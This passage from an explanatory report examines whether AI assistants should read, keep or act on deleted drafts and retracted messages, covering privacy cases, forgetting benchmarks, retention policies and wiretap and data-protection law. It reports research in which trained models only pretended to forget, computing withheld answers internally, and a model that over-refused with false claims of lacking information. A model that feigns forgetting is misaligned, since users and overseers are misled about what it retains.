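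Privacy campaigners and people with mental health problems objected that a bully or an abusive former partner could use the alerts to learn when someone was vulnerable. The campaigner Adrian Short started a petition asking Twitter to shut the app down. Samaritans replied that the tweets were already public, but suspended the app on 7 November, after nine days, and closed it permanently in March 2015. Many of the people who wrote the tweets objected to a charity using them to alert others, even though they had published the tweets and had not withdrawn them. Users would have even more reason to object if they had erased the words.

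The other case concerns Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose volunteers support people in crisis by text. Reierson (2024), in *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”*, sets out the history. In 2016 the charity's website promised researchers that it would "NEVER" share its data for commercial use, but the promise was gone by late July 2017. Loris.ai, a customer service software company, was founded that November, and in January 2018 it received a licence to use the charity's conversations with identifying details removed. Both organisations had the same chief executive.

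Politico reported the arrangement on 28 January 2022. Crisis Text Line ended it three days later and said it had asked Loris to delete the data. In March, Brendan Carr of the Federal Communications Commission asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the charity's consent practices. Reierson, a former volunteer and a critic of the charity, argues that neither the people in crisis nor the volunteers gave meaningful consent. Crisis Text Line did give texters a link to terms of service that mentioned future uses of data. The case is a reason for caution about relying on consent, because people in distress are unlikely to read such terms, and a company can change its purposes after they agree.

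Neither case includes data on whether fewer people asked for help afterwards. But both show that people may lose trust even when intentions are good or names have been removed.

An allegation about deleted selfies comes closer to withdrawn text. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook (now Meta), told a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that the company had helped advertisers reach teenagers who felt worthless or insecure. She said it could detect when a teenage girl deleted a selfie, and that advertisers could then show her ads for beauty products. She makes the same claim in her memoir, *Careless People*. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims". When an Australian newspaper reported similar claims about teenagers' emotions in 2017, Facebook said it did not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state.

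The claim about selfies appears to rest on Wynn-Williams's account, so it remains an allegation. It still illustrates a risk for any company that reads deletions. If the company can tell when someone feels bad enough to delete something, it could use that to offer them help or to sell them something, and users can't see which it is doing.

### How large the effect would have to be

If reading drafts only made some people stop typing them, it would just help fewer people. It would do more harm than good only if people in danger also held back messages they would otherwise have sent.

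The invented figures used earlier for false alarms give a rough idea of the break-even point. Asking a gentle question about deleted drafts produced a net gain of about 60,000 points, or 60 for each of the 1,000 people in acute danger. Suppose that other people in danger tell the assistant openly, and that its reply to each of them is worth 100 points, the same as the question. Let *r* be the number who tell it openly for each one who types something and deletes it. Let *k* be the share of deleted drafts that people go on typing once they know that the assistant reads them. The gain disappears if open disclosures fall by

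*g* = 0.6 × *k* ÷ *r*.

| People who tell the assistant openly, for each who deletes | Break-even fall if nobody stops typing drafts | Break-even fall if half the drafts disappear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 30% |
| 10 | 6% | 3% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Suppose ten people tell the assistant something openly for each one who types it and deletes it. A 5% fall in open disclosures, like the fall in Google searches after the Snowden revelations, would cancel most of the gain from acting on deleted drafts. If people also stopped writing half of those drafts, acting on them would do more harm than good. The true fall might be much smaller, because fearing a government is different from fearing a chatbot's question. It might also be larger, because people care more about a confession of suicidal thoughts than about an article on dirty bombs.

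The break-even point would be higher if people who stopped confiding in an assistant told a friend or doctor instead, as Sophie Rottenberg's mother believes her daughter might have done. It would be lower if, as seems likely, a good reply to an open message helped more than a question about a deleted one. The calculation also leaves out the harm to everyone else who stops using the text box to think.

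A company could run a randomised trial to measure how much less people disclose when their drafts are watched. Adult volunteers would use an assistant for several weeks under one of three sets of terms. The first would keep drafts on the device, the second would let the assistant ask about deleted text, and the third would also let it alert a chosen contact. The assistant would have to act as the terms described, and clinicians would need to be available to all participants. Software on each device could count abandoned drafts without transmitting the words, much as Facebook did in 2012. The researchers would compare how often people in each group disclosed distress in the messages they sent, and ask them afterwards what they had held back.

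Researchers would also have to check whether the volunteers believed their drafts were being read. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, only 79.1% of those told before a chat that the chatbot intended to persuade them remembered this afterwards. Of those shown no notice at all, 29.5% said they had seen a label identifying the chatbot as AI. A trial that compared volunteers only by the condition they were assigned could miss a real effect, because some would never notice that the assistant was reading their drafts and others would assume it was when it wasn't.

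## Whether withdrawn text is really gone

Some users hold back because they doubt that the delete button removes anything, often with good reason. A sent message can remain in the model's context, in the assistant's long-term memory and on the company's servers. Editing or deleting it may clear only one of these copies.

### Editing a message and asking the assistant to ignore it

Chat products usually store a conversation as a tree. When a user edits a message, the software adds the new version beside the old one, and the chat continues on a new branch. In case B, it works roughly like this:

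1. The user sends "Can I take ibuprofen with my lithium?" and the model replies.
2. The user changes the question to "Can I take ibuprofen?", which starts a second branch.
3. The software builds a new context window from the messages on that branch. The first question and its reply are on the other branch, so the model doesn't receive them.

The model then answers as if nobody had mentioned lithium, unless the assistant has saved that detail as a memory. But the old branch usually stays in the chat, and the user can return to it by pressing an arrow beside the message. In case C, a partner who picks up the phone could see the old branch by pressing the same arrow.

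The user in case C may not be able to delete just one message. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) found that Gemini let users delete individual prompts, while ChatGPT users had to delete the whole conversation. A ChatGPT user who wants to keep the rest of the chat can only edit the message, which may leave the old version in the conversation tree, or ask the assistant to forget it.

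A message stays in the context after the user asks the assistant to forget it. If the request repeats what the message said, as in "forget that my partner hits me", the model receives that information twice.

### Tests of whether models can disregard text

Ohrimenko describes a ChatGPT user who shared a fact and asked the assistant to forget it, but the fact reappeared in the next exchange. Microsoft's Copilot said it would not keep a piece of sensitive information, and the user also removed it from the list of saved memories, but Copilot referred to it again.

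These are single examples, but Ohrimenko also ran a larger test with two small OpenAI models. The models received facts about invented people or authors, then requests to remove some of those facts. The table shows how often they could still answer questions about the facts they were asked to remove.

| Model | Facts | Correct before the request | Correct after the request | Correct if never told |
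| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Invented people | 100% | 96% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Invented authors | 75% | 70% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 nano | Invented people | 100% | 98.5% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | Invented authors | 89% | 95% | 35% |

In the last row, asking the model to forget the fact improved its recall. Ohrimenko suggests this happened because the request repeated the fact and placed it closer to the question.

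Larger and newer models might do better. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on 50 artificial conversations containing 135 requests to forget something. Each conversation had a twin in which small talk replaced the requests. A model usually got credit for forgetting a fact only if it could recall that fact in the twin, so it couldn't score well just by having a poor memory.

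With the whole conversation in context, GPT-5.6 Luna responded correctly to 26.8% of direct questions about the targets of these requests. DeepSeek's model responded correctly to 53.6%, but partly because it refused too often. It answered only 46% of questions about unrelated facts correctly, and 66 of its 81 failures there were replies that it didn't have the information.

The researchers also tried to extract the forgotten facts with role play, yes-or-no guesses and other indirect questions. These attempts failed 27.6% of the time with GPT-5.6 Luna and 32.9% of the time with DeepSeek's model. Something similar could easily happen in case C if a partner holding the phone typed "What have I told you about my relationship?" An assistant that had promised to forget the message might repeat it.

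Xie and colleagues' headline result is that no system fully passed more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%). That standard is very strict, since one wrong answer about an unrelated fact is enough to fail a request. The separate scores are a fairer measure, but they are still poor.

Models handle replacements better than removals. When the user asked to replace an old value with a new one, every system that Xie and colleagues tested on these two models gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time. But the systems usually still revealed the old value when questioned indirectly. So an assistant told "actually, just answer about ibuprofen" would probably answer the new question but could still mention lithium later.

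In *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,000 conversations containing information they were supposed to forget. The models did well when they had nothing to forget, but much worse when they did. Models with stronger memories were not reliably better at forgetting, so improving memory may not solve the problem.

Training a model to forget on request may only teach it to withhold the information. In *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues trained models to reply "forgot" when a question touched on something marked for forgetting. The models still worked out the correct answer in their middle layers and switched to "forgot" only at the end, which the researchers describe as pretending to forget.

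All these tests check whether a model reveals withdrawn facts, but ignoring withdrawn text in the strict sense also means not letting it influence the answer in other ways. Suppose an assistant in case C never mentions the violence but, because of the deleted message, gives unusually cautious advice about the week in the cabin. It would pass most of these tests while acting on the deleted message.

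### Rewording a question several times

Users often correct themselves in a new message without editing the old one. *Unable to Forget* (2025) measured how well models retrieve the latest item after a series of similar, outdated ones. Accuracy fell in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of earlier items, or roughly

accuracy = *a* − *b* × log₁₀(*n*),

where *n* is the number of earlier items and *a* and *b* depend on the model. Going from one outdated item to ten therefore costs about as much accuracy as going from ten to 100. A user who rewords a question twice has little to fear from this, but someone who keeps revising a plan over a long chat has more.

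A model's own earlier replies can also make its later answers worse. The blog post *ICLR 2026 Outstanding Paper* reports that in the study *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, the performance of 15 models fell by an average of 39% when users gave their instructions over several messages instead of in one. According to the study's conclusion, quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *Interesting research*, the models made premature assumptions and relied too much on their earlier replies. In case B, if the user corrects the question in a new message, the model still sees its earlier advice about lithium and may build on it. If the user edits the question instead, both the original wording and that advice drop out of the context.

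### Replies that carry the deleted words

Deleting a single message can leave its content in the replies to it. In an example that Ohrimenko tried on Gemini, a user removed the messages that mentioned living in Paris, but the remaining replies still revealed the location. In case C, the assistant might have answered "I'm sorry that your partner is hurting you", in which case removing only the user's message would achieve very little.

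Ohrimenko's solution is to define deletion by what each reply was based on. Let *m* be the message that the user wants removed. A reply depends on *m* if *m* was in the context when the model wrote it, or if the context contained another reply that depends on *m*. Let Dep(*m*) be the set containing *m* and everything that depends on it. Deletion then turns the chat history *H* into a new history

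*H*′ = *H* − Dep(*m*).

The rule also covers replies the model wrote without receiving *m*. In one of Ohrimenko's conversations, the model received only the five latest messages. Its final reply still revealed where the user lived, because it drew on an earlier reply written when the model could still see the first message.

Ohrimenko built a system called DeLLM that applies the rule. It gives the model only the few past messages most relevant to each question, and records which messages went into each reply. When the user deletes a message, DeLLM uses those records to remove every reply that depends on it. After deletion, the model answered questions about the invented people correctly only 2.5% of the time, close to the rate for a model that had never received the facts. Its accuracy did not fall on facts that users had not asked to remove.

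Simply searching for messages that resemble the deleted one worked less well. At one setting, the model could still answer 9% of questions about the deleted facts, and its accuracy on the facts it was meant to keep fell from 100% to 86%. Searching aggressively enough to match DeLLM reduced that accuracy to 25.8%.

DeLLM can reduce accuracy, because a model given fewer past messages may lack useful information. On one set of long human conversations, accuracy was five to seven percentage points lower with DeLLM than with the full history. DeLLM also doesn't track links between the user's own messages. If someone deletes "I live in Paris" but has also written about running beside the Seine, the second message stays.

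In an ordinary chatbot, every reply depends on the whole conversation so far, so Dep(*m*) includes every later reply. Applying the rule strictly would mean restarting the conversation from just before the deleted message. Editing a message already does this to the model's context, since the new branch leaves out everything that followed the old version.

The non-use view can therefore work for edited turns, as long as the software starts a new branch and no memory carries the old text across. For a retracted message, the company also has to remove the later replies, or at least those that used the message. The test results also strengthen the case for keeping abandoned drafts away from the model entirely.

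### Memories that outlive the chat

Whether an assistant's memories disappear when the user deletes the chat they came from depends on the product.

| Assistant | What happens to a memory when the user deletes the chat it came from |
| --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | A separately saved memory stays until the user deletes it |
| Claude, current version | The memory stays until the user deletes it |
| Claude, older version still offered to some businesses | The assistant's summary of past chats drops the information, within 24 hours |
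| Gemini | Gemini stops using information from that chat to personalise replies |

The older version of Claude periodically summarized the user's chats, so deleting a chat also removed it from the next summary. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the current version saves individual topics during the conversation, and these remain after the user deletes the chat. A user accustomed to the older version might reasonably expect deleting the chat to remove the saved topics too.

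An assistant that saves memories during a chat could save a fact from the first version of a message, then use it when answering the edited version. Neither Anthropic's page nor OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains what happens to a memory when the user edits the message it came from.

Claude's default settings would probably prevent this in case B, because Claude doesn't save health information unless the user turns on a setting for sensitive topics. The first time Claude declines to save something sensitive, it shows a notice in the chat and offers to turn the setting on. That is a fair way to ask for consent, but in case C a partner looking at the screen might wonder what the sensitive topic was. Anthropic's list of sensitive topics includes health, religion, politics and "other similar areas" but doesn't mention domestic violence, so the user can't be sure that the deleted message is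 covered.

ChatGPT users may have to delete a fact from several places. OpenAI advises them to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information, then check the memory summary, other chats, files and connected apps. The summary may not show everything that ChatGPT remembers. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a fact but leaves the source in place. This resembles telling a model to ignore a message, an instruction that models follow poorly.

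Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) tells users to delete a past chat if they don't want Gemini to use information from it to personalise replies. But Google also says that Gemini may use sensitive information from chats while its memory feature is on, and that instructions users have saved separately remain until deleted.

OpenAI says that even with memory off, ChatGPT may use limited context from past chats for safety in "rare, high-risk situations", including in temporary chats. This probably refers at least partly to the "safety summaries" that OpenAI described in May 2026, which carry signs of possible self-harm or harm to others from one chat into another. OpenAI reported that the summaries made no meaningful difference to users' preferences in everyday chats. It doesn't say on its memory help page whether deleting a chat also removes it from a safety summary.

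If deletion doesn't affect this context, ChatGPT could respond to a danger mentioned only in text the user had deleted, which is close to what the duty-to-help view recommends. The user would have no obvious way to find out, since the page describes no control for viewing or removing the context. On the consent view, OpenAI should at least tell users whether deletion affects it.

### What the companies keep

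The table compares the retention rules for personal accounts in Google's notice, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*.

| Type of text | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deleted chats | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | No single deadline given |
| Temporary or incognito chats | Up to 30 days | No separate period given | 72 hours |
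| Chats flagged for safety or abuse | Longer if security requires it | Up to 2 years, and safety scores up to 7 years | Longer if security or abuse prevention requires it |
| Chats read by human reviewers | No separate period given | No separate period given | Up to 3 years, even if the user deletes them |
| Chats sent as feedback | No separate period given | 5 years | Up to 3 years if reviewed |
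| Abandoned drafts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Replaced versions of edited turns | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

"Deleted" usually means that the user can no longer see the chat and that the company plans to erase it. OpenAI makes an exception for chats it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account. Anthropic may keep chats in a similar form for up to five years if the user has allowed training. Deleting a chat keeps it out of Anthropic's future training, but not out of training runs in progress or models already trained.

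Google deletes saved Gemini activity after 18 months unless the user chooses another period. It separates reviewed chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, which protects privacy but also means the user can't have them deleted. Deleting a shared chat doesn't remove its public link either, according to a Google help page.

When Anthropic's automated systems flag text for breaking its rules, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the scores those systems give it for up to seven. "My partner hits me" breaks no obvious rule, so the company would normally erase it within 30 days. A question about how to hurt the partner might trigger a flag, and deleting the question wouldn't remove the flag.

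Businesses get different terms, which can be hard to reconcile. Anthropic says on its memory page that it keeps organisations' incognito chats for at least 30 days for safety purposes. On its retention page for business customers, it says that it deletes these chats within 30 days unless they are flagged. Both can be true only if it deletes unflagged chats on exactly the thirtieth day, so one of the descriptions is probably imprecise.

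The lack of a rule about drafts is harder to interpret. Google's notice refers to prompts that users "submit or speak", which suggests that it doesn't cover unsent text. But Google also collects "interaction logs", and the notice doesn't explain whether they could record typing. A company that never receives drafts doesn't need a rule about them. But if autocomplete sends drafts to a server, as it seems to have done for some ChatGPT users, those users need a rule to know how long the company keeps them.

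A short explanation would be enough. Lime Connect's *Can I see a preview of what contacts are typing?*, a help page for customer service software, says the company doesn't permanently save typing previews and includes only submitted text in the transcript. A similar rule could cover replaced versions. Anthropic already tells developers who build agents with its tools that deleting a memory doesn't delete its earlier versions, which remain for a set period.

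### The *New York Times* preservation order

A court can also stop a company from deleting text. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar claims. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence that it had reproduced their articles.

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete. The publishers had argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls might be especially likely to delete their chats, but nobody had measured this. The dispute therefore depended partly on a guess about why people delete things, and an assistant might make similar guesses about deleted drafts.

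The order covered most personal accounts, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or developers whose agreements with OpenAI said it would store none of their data. Many users learned of the order only weeks later. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had been preserving deleted and temporary chats since mid-May. It quoted a user who was astonished that deleted chats were "actually not deleted", and whose post drew more than a million views.

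OpenAI objected to the order, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. In a public response to the newspaper's demands, OpenAI said its normal rule was still to erase deleted chats within 30 days unless it had to keep them for legal or security reasons. The order temporarily required it to keep chats it would otherwise have erased.

On 9 October 2025, Judge Wang approved an agreement ending the order. As of 26 September, OpenAI no longer had to preserve newly deleted chats, except those from certain accounts the publishers had identified. It still had to keep what it had already preserved, so a user who deleted a message during the summer of 2025 could not assume it was gone by the winter.

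The publishers and OpenAI also disagreed about how many chats the publishers could see. Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats. On 5 January 2026, Judge Stein upheld the order. He accepted that users had a privacy interest in their chats, but thought that the size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and the limits on who could see the chats protected that interest well enough. He also noted that users had submitted them to OpenAI voluntarily.

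That last point would be much harder to make about an abandoned draft, since the user never submitted it. But if the draft is on a company's server, someone could still ask a court to order the company to preserve it. A company that keeps drafts only on the user's device has no drafts to hand over, and doesn't have to rely on a judge to treat them differently from submitted text.

### Whether a company can plead privacy

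Suppose a company's assistant says nothing about the deleted message in case C, and the company says this was to respect the user's privacy. That explanation is good if the message is gone, but less convincing if the company still has it and uses it for something else.

If a company says its assistant ignores deleted text to protect the user's privacy, the strength of that explanation depends largely on how the company uses the text it keeps. A backup that nobody opens for 30 days hardly conflicts with the explanation, and neither does a copy kept under a court order. A company that scans deleted chats for abuse has already decided that some purposes justify reading them, so it needs to explain why the user's own safety isn't one of them. The explanation is weakest if reviewers read deleted chats to improve the product, because the company is then using the user's words for its own benefit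 while citing the user's privacy as a reason not to help.

A company in that position could reply that using a chat without the user's name is different from confronting the user with it. Google's reviewers, for example, can't easily contact the person whose chat they are reading. The difference is real, and for someone whose partner checks their phone, it may be the most important one. But this reply is an argument about the dangers of responding, and the company should make it openly instead of implying that it no longer has the text.

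A company's inconsistency also doesn't prove that it should help. It could become consistent by keeping less, and people who oppose using withdrawn text would say that it should. Users still have a claim to have their words left alone even if a company has already used those words for something else, just as someone who reads a neighbour's letters doesn't gain the right to give advice about them.

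The duty-to-help view doesn't justify long retention either. To ask whether someone is safe, an assistant needs the deleted message for minutes, not 30 days, unless it is looking for a pattern of repeated messages.

Companies may be able to check the text for misuse without storing it. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic requires business customers of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to let it keep their data for 30 days. OpenAI was testing a system that looks for misuse across related interactions and sends the company only a narrow safety signal, without the prompts or replies. Customers can keep the data on their own systems or hold the encryption keys.

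OpenAI designed that system to catch misuse rather than distress, but a similar one could run on a user's phone and look for signs of danger in deleted messages. The assistant could then ask the user a question without the company ever having the text. An alert alone would be a poor basis for anything more intrusive, because nobody at the company could read the message to check whether it was a false alarm.

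## What the law asks of a company that sees withdrawn text

A company that never receives a user's deleted words avoids most of the legal trouble they can cause. Wiretap and data protection rules make it risky to collect text that people haven't chosen to share. A company that sees signs of danger in that text and does nothing also faces risk under companion chatbot laws and from lawsuits by bereaved families. Lawmakers didn't write these rules with deleted drafts in mind, so courts would have to reason from cases about keyboards, web forms and psychotherapy.

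### Whether an unsent draft is a communication

The federal Wiretap Act forbids intercepting an "electronic communication", and it is unclear whether that includes words someone typed and never sent. In a 2004 case, a man called Ropp had fitted a recording device to the cable between a woman's keyboard and her office computer. In *Order re: Motion to Dismiss*, Judge Feess agreed that the device intercepted her keystrokes but dismissed the charge, because the act covers only transmissions by a system that affects interstate or foreign commerce, and these signals never left her computer. Feess called the recording "a gross invasion of privacy" but thought that only Congress could close the gap.

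Other courts have disagreed. Covington's *Key Issues in Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA) Litigation* (2020) cites a federal appeal in which the judges held that a program that recorded everything a person typed had intercepted messages "in flight". It also cites a Massachusetts case in which the court reached a similar conclusion about a key logger that captured a message while its author was writing it.

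An October 2024 ruling is more useful for AI assistants. TikTok users alleged that the company's in-app browser logged what they typed on other companies' websites, and Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer let their federal and Californian wiretap claims proceed, according to MediaPost's *TikTok Must Face Privacy Claims Over In-App Browser*. *Every Keystroke You Make* (Munir, Demir and colleagues, 2025) adds that the court distinguished between recording keystrokes only on the device, which may fall outside wiretap law, and sending them elsewhere as the user types, which could fall within it.

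On that reasoning, a draft that stays in the browser is probably not a communication, while one that travels to a server for autocomplete probably is, even if the user never presses "send". It is less clear whom the user is communicating with. The assistant's maker would argue that it was a party to the communication and so could not have eavesdropped on it. The user could reply that they had not yet said anything to the company. No court appears to have settled this for a chatbot's message box.

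Wiretap law matters much less for edited turns and retracted messages. In *Boulton v. Community.com, Inc*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, repeated its rule that interception means acquiring a message during transmission, not from storage. Under that rule, a company that rereads a message after the user deletes it isn't intercepting it.

### California's stricter rule

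The federal act usually permits interception if one party consents. The California Invasion of Privacy Act, passed in 1967, requires everyone's consent. Section 631 bans reading a message in transit, and section 632 bans recording a confidential conversation. According to Jones Day's *Legislature and Appellate Court Bring Clarity to California Invasion of Privacy Act* (2026), people can sue for $5,000 per violation. A feature that broke the law once for each of 100,000 Californians could therefore, in theory, cost a company $500 million.

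Some early lawsuits concerned text much like an abandoned draft. The complaint in *Cohen v. New Moosejaw LLC et al* (2017) alleged that a clothing retailer's website sent what visitors typed to a marketing company, NaviStone, "regardless of whether the user completes the form or clicks 'Submit'". A New York judge dismissed the claims in 2018, but MediaPost's *Marketing Tech Company NaviStone Must Face 'Eavesdropping' Claims* reports that a California judge later let a similar case against the same companies go ahead.

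Outside companies still collect text that people type into web forms but don't submit. Munir and colleagues filled in forms on a sample of 15,000 websites without submitting them. On at least 3.18% of the sites, outside companies' scripts captured keystrokes and sent them to those companies' servers. One such script was Google's custom search box, which uses the text for autocomplete. The researchers call all of this keystroke capture, including Google's, wiretapping in a technical sense. They leave open whether it is illegal, since that also depends on consent.

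A business that reads typing on its own website can usually defend itself by arguing that it is a party to the conversation. Blank Rome's *Ninth Circuit Scrutinizes California Wiretap Law* (2025) describes how this defence defeated a claim against Papa John's over session replay. Outside suppliers are more exposed. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) describes a case about an AI system that took pizza orders, in which the judge applied a "capability" test based on whether the supplier could use the conversations for its own purposes. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a newer suit in which the plaintiff quotes an AI supplier's privacy policy to show that it uses callers' words to improve its models. A shop that feeds typing previews to another company's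 chatbot therefore runs a greater risk than a chatbot maker that reads its own message box.

A company also needs consent before it collects the text. Goodwin (2023) explains that in *Javier v. Assurance IQ* the Ninth Circuit rejected consent that a visitor gave on submitting a form, because the recording had begun when the page loaded. Under the same rule, a company that read an abandoned draft would not be able to rely on permission it got from the user afterward.

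Defendants have often won by arguing that nobody read the messages in transit. In *Gutierrez v. Converse*, a case about a shoe company's chat box, the Ninth Circuit found evidence at most that an outside supplier could read the messages, which was not enough, according to Mayer Brown (2025). Inside Privacy's *Court Grants Summary Judgment* (2025) reports that another court held that session replay data is unreadable until software has stored and reassembled it. These arguments would be weaker for an AI assistant that finishes a user's phrase or starts an early answer, because its software has to process the words as they arrive. In *Mikulsky v. Bloomingdale's, LLC* (2025), a nonbinding decision, the Ninth Circuit revived a claim because the plaintiff had alleged real-time capture of what she communicated, not merely information about it.

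Plaintiffs in federal court must also show a concrete harm. In *Popa v. Microsoft Corporation*, Rakoff (2025) found none where session replay had tracked a woman browsing for pet supplies. A deleted sentence about suicide is far more private, and *Ninth Circuit Dismisses “Session Replay” Lawsuit*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warns companies that record users' text not to take much comfort from the ruling. In July 2026 a judge dismissed a suit over Gemini's access to Gmail, Chat and Meet because, Bleicher and Landis explain, the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini accessed. The plaintiffs have since amended their complaint.

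The law remains unsettled. Bloomberg Government's *Privacy Suits Under California Wiretap Law Stand on Shaky Ground* (2026) describes judges as "all over the map". California's governor has since signed a bill that stops private suits over websites and apps under the section of the state's wiretap act on devices that record routing information, but sections 631 and 632 still apply. Law360's *Calif. Gov. Pushes For More In Signing Bill Limiting CIPA Suits* reports that he urged lawmakers to go further.

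### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including a half-typed sentence that a company can link to an account, whether or not that sentence counts as a communication. The company must have a lawful basis for using the text and must collect only what its purpose requires. This second rule, called *data minimisation*, is hard to satisfy if an ordinary chatbot collects drafts, because it can answer the message a user sends without the versions they rejected. A separate EU rule generally requires consent before a company reads information from someone's device, unless reading it is strictly necessary for a service they asked for.

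Health data has stricter protection than ordinary data, and explicit consent is the most realistic way for a consumer chatbot to meet the stricter rule. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the stricter rule applies to all of it. A continuous feed of users' typing fits that description well, because the company can't know in advance which drafts will mention lithium or suicide.

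In Europe, users can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. A Ulysses contract that let an assistant keep reading drafts after the user objected would therefore be hard to enforce there. An agreement that lets the assistant ask the user about a message even if they delete it is easier to defend, provided the user can cancel the agreement with one click.

The GDPR also gives people a right to have their data erased, for example when they withdraw consent or when the company no longer needs the data. Exceptions cover legal obligations and legal claims. Editing a question isn't obviously a request for erasure, but the company would still have to explain why it needs the old version.

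One lawful basis for using personal data is that it is necessary to protect someone's "vital interests", which essentially means their life. For health data, this basis applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. Someone typing a resignation letter can normally give or refuse consent, so a company could not use this basis to scan everyone's drafts for suicidal thoughts. It would have a much better argument if a user wrote that they had taken an overdose and then stopped replying.

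### Inferring emotion from typing

The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Biometric data here includes measurements of behaviour as well as of the body. The law firm Freshfields notes that the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) count keystroke patterns as biometric data and extend the ban to inferring intentions. According to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, the ban doesn't cover inferring emotions from written text alone.

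So under this ban, an employer's assistant could infer that a writer was unhappy from the words "I don't want to be here any more", but not from pauses and bursts of backspacing. That distinction fits the research on typing fairly well, since words are better evidence of distress than backspaces. But it could cause problems for software that gives students feedback from keystroke logs, because a model that describes a student as anxious after they delete a sentence may be inferring an emotion from biometric data. The safety exception is narrow, and the Commission's guidelines don't allow employers to use it for a system that looks for burnout or depression.

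The ban doesn't cover a general chatbot that people use at home. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a system outside the bans may still be unlawful under the GDPR.

### Laws on companion chatbots

New York and California require makers of companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal users. New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers AI companions designed to simulate a lasting human relationship. Makers must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation or self-harm "expressed by a user to the AI companion", and must refer the user to a crisis service when they detect it. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a similar referral "if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm". People injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

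New York's wording makes it hard to count an abandoned draft, because a user who erases a sentence before sending it hasn't expressed it to the companion, even if the software received it. A retracted message or the first version of an edited turn does count, because the user sent it and neither law has an exception for text the user later deletes.

California's wording is looser because it doesn't specify to whom the user must express the thought. A court would probably take "expresses" to mean in the conversation, because the law regulates how a chatbot engages with its users. But a lawyer could argue that typing is enough, since someone can express despair in a diary that nobody reads. The law's purpose gives that argument some support, because a person who deletes a suicidal sentence may need the referral as much as one who sends it. Even on this broader reading, a company that keeps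 drafts on the user's device could say it had nothing to detect.

Both laws require a response similar to openly offering help, but neither requires the company to call the police or the user's family. Neither law covers cases B and C, because a dangerous combination of medicines and a violent partner are not suicidal ideation. Whether a general assistant counts as a companion depends on its design. California's law excludes bots used only for customer service or productivity, but a general chatbot that remembers its users and can meet their social needs might qualify.

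### The duty to protect

The best-known American duty to act on a private disclosure comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they let him go, and nobody warned her. Poddar killed her two months later. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that when therapists determine, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious threat to another person, they must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

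The court based this duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient. Normally, people have no legal duty to control another person or to warn that person's potential victims. Supporters of extending *Tarasoff* to AI companies argue that some chatbots invite users to confide in them as they would in a therapist, and that the company may be the only one to know of a threat. Opponents reply that a chatbot company has no clinical training or professional standard for judging danger, and hasn't met the user. With so many users, even a small error rate would also lead police to visit many innocent people.

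The duty is well known but would be of limited help with withdrawn text. It concerns danger to others, and in *Bellah v. Greenspan* (1978) a California appeal court refused to extend it to warning the parents of a suicidal patient, so it does not cover case A. It does not fit case C either, because the user there is the victim rather than the source of the threat. The closest fit would be a case where a user typed "I'm going to kill my partner" and deleted it. But California has since limited therapists' liability to cases where a patient has communicated to them a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. A threat in an abandoned draft might not count as communicated, though one in a retracted message could.

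A company that wants to warn someone may be allowed to do more than it is required to do. The federal law on stored communications allows providers to disclose messages to the authorities in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, but doesn't require them to.

### Lawsuits over warning signs

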